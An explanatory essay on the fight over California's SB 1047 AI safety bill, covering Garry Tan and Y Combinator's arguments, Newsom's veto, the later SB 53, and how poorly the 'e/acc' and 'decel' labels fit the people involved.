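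Suppose a startup spent $2 million on computing power to adapt an open-weight model that was itself covered by the bill. At the price implied by the bill's thresholds, $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, this would buy 2×10²⁴ operations, a fifteenth of what the June text required before an adapted model counted as a new covered model. The startup would have had no duties under the bill, so Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to write that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm was right that the June text set no minimum cost for adaptation, so much cheaper computing could eventually have brought small firms in. The $10 million minimum added in August removed that possibility, and would have exempted the startup because it spent only a fifth of that amount.

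A startup that built on an open model could still have suffered if the model's developer stopped publishing new ones. It could keep using its existing copy, but that would soon fall behind newer models. It could adapt a model that cost less than $100 million to train, which might be weaker, or rent access to a closed model, whose owner could raise the price. Wiener repeatedly answered that the bill didn't apply to startups, which was true but didn't address this concern.

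The likelihood of this depended on companies such as Meta, which had told Wiener that the bill would discourage it from releasing its open model, Llama. Meta had an obvious interest in making that threat. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill never became law, but the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

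### The veto and SB 53

Both houses passed the final bill by about three to one at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether developers deployed their models in high-risk settings, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill.

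Newsom's first reason is nearly the opposite of the founders' complaint that the bill would reach too many small developers. His second resembles the argument by NVCA and others that the state should regulate dangerous uses rather than the underlying technology. Y Combinator got the result it wanted, but Newsom did not endorse the claims in its letter when he vetoed the bill.

Supporters of the bill were scornful. Scott Alexander, who gathered accounts from anonymous campaigners for a post on Astral Codex Ten, wrote that none of the bill's opponents had opposed it for exempting small models, and that regulating how AI is used would not stop terrorists, who were unlikely to obey California law. He also cited a poll, whose wording both sides had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

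Alexander attributed the veto largely to political connections. His main example was the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. He wrote that "something vaguely similar probably applies" to Tan, but this is a guess, and he gave no details of any dealings between Tan and the governor. He was harshest about Newsom, whom he called dull and venal. He also described Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as confrontational and dishonest.

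Wiener returned in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53, which drew on a report by experts Newsom convened after his veto. Newsom signed it, and it has been in force since January 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety reports on their most capable models, and it protects employees who report dangers. In an interview with Zeff (2025), *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Wiener called SB 1047 "more of a liability bill" and SB 53 "more of a transparency bill". SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, and its maximum fine is $1 million.

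Y Combinator has no known public position on SB 53. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, but not Y Combinator. Wiener told Zeff that startups had been "less engaged" that year because the bill focused on the largest companies.

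## How well did the labels "e/acc" and "decel" fit the two sides?

Both labels fitted badly. In May 2024, around the time a journalist last saw "e/acc" on his profile, Tan told an audience in Washington that AI regulation was "likely necessary". This is hard to reconcile with the e/acc founders' belief that regulators cannot understand what they are trying to steer. "Decel" fairly describes people who want AI development to stop or slow down, but accelerationists also used it for people who wanted safety tests while development continued.

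### Tan's talk in Washington

Tan spoke to the Economic Club of Washington, D.C. on 22 May. Miriam Vogel, who runs the responsible-AI organisation EqualAI, asked how he taught the subject to startups struggling to survive. According to the club's transcript, *Executive Conversation* (2024), he backed the work of NIST, the US standards institute, and "large parts" of President Biden's executive order on AI. He thought officials had been right not to be prescriptive. He called some of the bills coming out of California, and even San Francisco, "the bad version". He did not name SB 1047, but its sponsor, Scott Wiener, represents San Francisco.

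Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 1047 used the same threshold. Tan didn't say which parts of the order he liked, so he may have disliked the reporting requirement. But if he accepted it, he objected to the bill's legal duties and penalties, not to government monitoring of the largest models.

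Tan also recommended Ian Hogarth as someone thoughtful to learn from. Hogarth, an investor whose concert-listings startup had gone through Y Combinator, chaired the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. In April 2023 he had published a Financial Times essay headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". By the usual standards of accelerationists on X, Hogarth was a decel. Tan praised him for trying to support innovation while reducing "the worst possible harms", and for being alert to the concentration of power.

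Earlier in the talk Tan had said that there "likely are risks around bioterror" and risks of cyberattacks. (The transcript doesn't name the speaker of this answer, but the moderator had just put the question to Tan.) He then asked for a "much more measured approach". He feared that if lawmakers wrote rules for a "sci-fi concern" that was not yet present, they might create a monopoly of a few models whose owners could charge everyone else what they liked. He said he had nightmares about a winner-take-all AI market.

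Bioterror and cyberattacks were two of the main harms that SB 1047 covered, so Tan agreed with the bill's supporters on more than his posts suggested. By "sci-fi" he therefore presumably meant an AI system that escapes human control, though he didn't define the term. He also gave no test for telling when a speculative danger has become a present one. This is a serious gap in his position because he expected AI to improve quickly, predicting in the same talk that models would pass the average human IQ within a few years.

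His other remarks were even further from e/acc doctrine. He said he would rather see 10,000 companies worth a billion dollars each than 10 worth a trillion. Both total $10 trillion, so his preference was about who owns the wealth. The e/acc founders used physics to rank civilisations by how much energy they use, a measure that gives no basis for that preference. Tan also thought it "probably a positive thing" that many leading AI laboratories were public benefit corporations, companies with a legal purpose besides profit. He recalled a founder who chose that form to keep a "relentless profit motive" from controlling human-level AI. Beff Jezos and bayeslord, by contrast, regarded the profit motive as the means by which civilisation thinks.

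Tan had reason to sound moderate in Washington, where he was lobbying as a chief executive and was meeting Senator Elizabeth Warren later that day. That same month he was calling San Francisco's transport chief a "decel". Still, less than two weeks later, he wrote much the same thing on his firm's website as he had said in Washington.

### The argument about concentration

In that article, Tan (2024), in *Why YC went to DC*, wrote that worries about open-source AI reaching bad actors had "so far proven to be overblown". It would be "far more dangerous", he thought, for lawmakers to give in to lobbying by the largest technology companies and close off AI development. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but with the talk and his firm's letter on SB 1047 it comes to this:

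1. Safety rules cost small companies more, in proportion to their size, than large ones.
2. The rules therefore help to leave AI in the hands of a few large companies.
3. That concentration is more dangerous than the harms the rules would prevent.
4. Lawmakers should therefore resist such rules.

The claim about cost is often true. If compliance costs a fixed amount, the more a company spends on training a model, the smaller that amount is relative to its training costs. There is also evidence from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology vendors and the market for those vendors became more concentrated.

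SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million per model, so an ordinary startup, well below that level, would have paid nothing to comply. If compliance cost $2 million per model, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million model and 0.2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model. The burden would be greatest for a company just above the threshold that was trying to catch up with the leaders. That would hurt competition, but most people don't picture such a company when Tan talks about a few founders in a garage. For ordinary startups, the better argument was that they could lose access to new open-weight models.

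It is much less clear that the threat of concentration came from safety rules. At the Y Combinator event in July where Wiener also spoke, Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, blamed the price of computing power, the scarcity of engineers and data, and the conduct of dominant firms (Khan, 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*). She described companies that attract developers with an open product and close it once they dominate the market. Her agency was also investigating partnerships between AI developers and the cloud companies that supply them. She did not mention safety rules as a cause. Her job was to enforce competition and consumer law, so her silence proves little about SB 1047, but her account explains why a handful of companies led the field before any such law existed.

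Khan also disagreed with Tan about misuse. She wanted open-weight models to flourish, for many of the reasons he did, but she warned of a "serious risk" that criminals would use them. She pointed out that criminals were already cloning voices for fraud and making sexual images of people, including children, without consent.

Tan's suspicion of the large companies had some basis. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to consider requiring licences for the most powerful models, and licensing is a well-known way for established firms to keep out newcomers. Altman did say that smaller companies and open-source projects should be spared. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California bill. OpenAI argued, much as Y Combinator had, that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. The companies would have had a reason to support the bill if they had expected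 to gain more from the harm to their rivals than it would cost them.

Anthropic's position gives some support to the suspicion of regulatory capture. The company keeps its best models closed, and after the August amendments its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". But Anthropic had also asked for weaker enforcement and got some of it, and a company that hoped the law would hurt its competitors would be unlikely to ask for that. Meta does not fit the regulatory-capture theory either. It was one of the largest technology companies and also a main supplier of the open models that startups used, so Big Tech and Little Tech were largely on the same side on this bill.

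Critics made the capture charge again in 2026. Matthew Petti argued in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence was making AI "more consolidated". Scott Alexander replied to such critics that October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He pointed out that experts with no ties to the big companies were just as worried, and that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to protect. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are insincere, but a weaker one to Tan, because a law can entrench the largest firms even if the people who wrote it and the companies that gain from it are sincere.

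Everything else depends on how the two dangers compare, and Tan put no probability on either. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". These are opinions, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, but the worry is common enough in the field that "sci-fi" is an odd word for it.

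Monopoly is also the easier of the two dangers to undo, because a court can break up a company, as Tan's allies in antitrust would like, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Tan might answer that a company with a monopoly on very capable AI could become too powerful for any court to break up. Many safety advocates fear this, which is one reason they want outsiders to inspect the leading laboratories.

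Someone can accept the first three steps without accepting the last, because lawmakers can exempt small companies, pay for public computing power, or pass safety and antitrust laws together. Tan himself wanted forceful intervention in other areas. He asked for rules to make the largest firms' products work with their rivals' and to stop those firms favouring their own services, and he supported a ban on non-compete clauses with "no carve outs, no limitations, no exceptions". Since he trusted regulators to redesign the market for apps, his objection to AI safety rules is an objection to badly aimed ones, and he has to argue it for each bill separately.

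### Whom "decel" described

The label "decel" fits some people, including Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she wrote that it matters far more to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much. She thinks over-regulation would do tiny harm compared with under-regulation, and that a halt would be unlikely to last an extremely long time. She compares the opposite view to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they never get warm again.

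Grace would not dispute that she wants to decelerate AI. But "decel" also suggests someone who dislikes technology in general, and she assumes that people will want AI back because it is so useful. The accelerationists' best reply is to question whether a halt would end, since governments have seldom been quick to lift restrictions on nuclear power, for instance.

The label "decel" fit most supporters of SB 1047 poorly, because the bill let developers keep training larger models as long as they tested them and took reasonable care. On Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast episode from the week of the final vote, the host said he would sign the bill because making companies disclose their safety plans was "simply a prudent step". He added that he had never expected it to chill AI research as badly as some opponents claimed. He could be called a decel only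 in the sense that testing takes time, and in that sense the word covers nearly everyone who accepts any precaution, including Tan, who praised NIST.

The label "decel" fits Elon Musk no better. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, founded his own AI company, xAI, within months, and endorsed SB 1047 the next year. In his earlier post, *sb 1047 our side of the story*, Alexander wrote that Musk's endorsement excited him most, because opponents had presented the bill as an attempt by "nanny-state Democrats" to crush progress. It was hard to call Musk an enemy of technology, though as a competitor and bitter critic of OpenAI he was hardly neutral.

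Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a third position, "d/acc", in his essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. The "d" stood mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin reasoned that some technologies make it easier to attack people and others to protect them, and that markets alone won't reliably produce the protective kind first. He wanted to speed up work on vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information, so that society would be harder to harm by the time AI became very powerful.

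Buterin shared Tan's fear of concentrated power and disliked plans that would give one company or government control of AI. He also thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it might replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he supported legal liability for harm from AI. If liability proved too weak, he suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Neither label fits him well, because he favors accelerating most technology but might support slowing AI at a critical moment.

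Buterin's plan is hard to apply because many tools serve both attack and defense. Software that finds security flaws, for example, helps whoever runs it first. But his position is probably closer than the e/acc founders' to what Tan said in Washington, because Buterin takes both bioterror and monopoly seriously, though Tan is not known to have adopted the plan.

The insult "decel" has become even less useful as the leading companies' positions have changed. In 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Two years earlier, Tan had proudly told the Economic Club that Y Combinator alumni started Anthropic.

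### Who stood to profit

Journalists noted in 2023 that many people with "e/acc" on their profiles made their living from new technology. Tan was one of them. He wrote that Y Combinator would fund more than 500 companies in 2024, almost all of them related to AI. He said each company received $500,000, which comes to at least $250 million. Those startups mostly build on other companies' models, so his business benefits when models are cheap and plentiful.

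Andreessen Horowitz was criticized more harshly for using the same "Little Tech" slogan. In June 2026, Mike Masnick wrote on the technology policy blog Techdirt that the firm's version always "rang hollow" because Marc Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years. This criticism doesn't apply to Tan, who has campaigned for antitrust action against the largest companies and wants to curb their power over app developers.

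A financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't make their arguments false. If a threshold fails to protect startups, that is true no matter who points it out. The interest matters more when outsiders have to take Tan's word, such as on how many founders would have left California. The same standard applies to safety researchers, whose salaries depend on people taking AI risk seriously.

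In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi considers the interests of everyone in the argument over open models. He notes that Nvidia sells more chips if many companies train models, that Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing them, and that academics, himself included, need them for research. He finds some of the cynicism "too naked to bear", but he thinks the underlying questions are important.

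### What Tan has said since 2025

Tan's known public remarks about AI in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about startups and productivity. He is not known to have discussed effective altruism again or given a view on catastrophic risk in those years. His profile no longer includes "e/acc".

Tan's firm, Y Combinator, signed an industry letter of July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which called for targeted legal measures instead of "sweeping restrictions" on useful AI techniques. The programmer Simon Willison thought the letter was meant to head off government limits on open-weight models in the name of safety. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed, including Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Tan had warned in 2024 that lobbying by the largest companies would close AI off, but several of those companies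 were now lobbying alongside his firm for open models.

Tan gave the clearest recent statement of his own expectations in an August 2026 conversation with Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. According to a Chinese transcript, Z Potentials' *喝点VC｜YC总裁Garry Tan* (2026), Tan claimed that one person with AI agents might now do 400 times the work they could do nine months earlier. But he expected society to change more slowly than people imagine, with the full transformation taking perhaps 20 years. 华尔街见闻's *AI颠覆没那么快，官僚体系会拖慢它20年*, a summary of his views on a Chinese financial news site, lists his reasons as bureaucracy, government regulation, and the inertia and middle management of large companies.

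According to that summary, Tan sees this slowness as a reason for optimism and thinks new companies will not easily displace large, established ones. An e/acc purist would want to remove the bureaucracy. Tan may be right that offices and ministries will adopt AI slowly, but this offers little protection against the bioterror and cyberattacks he named in 2024, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large company to reorganise.
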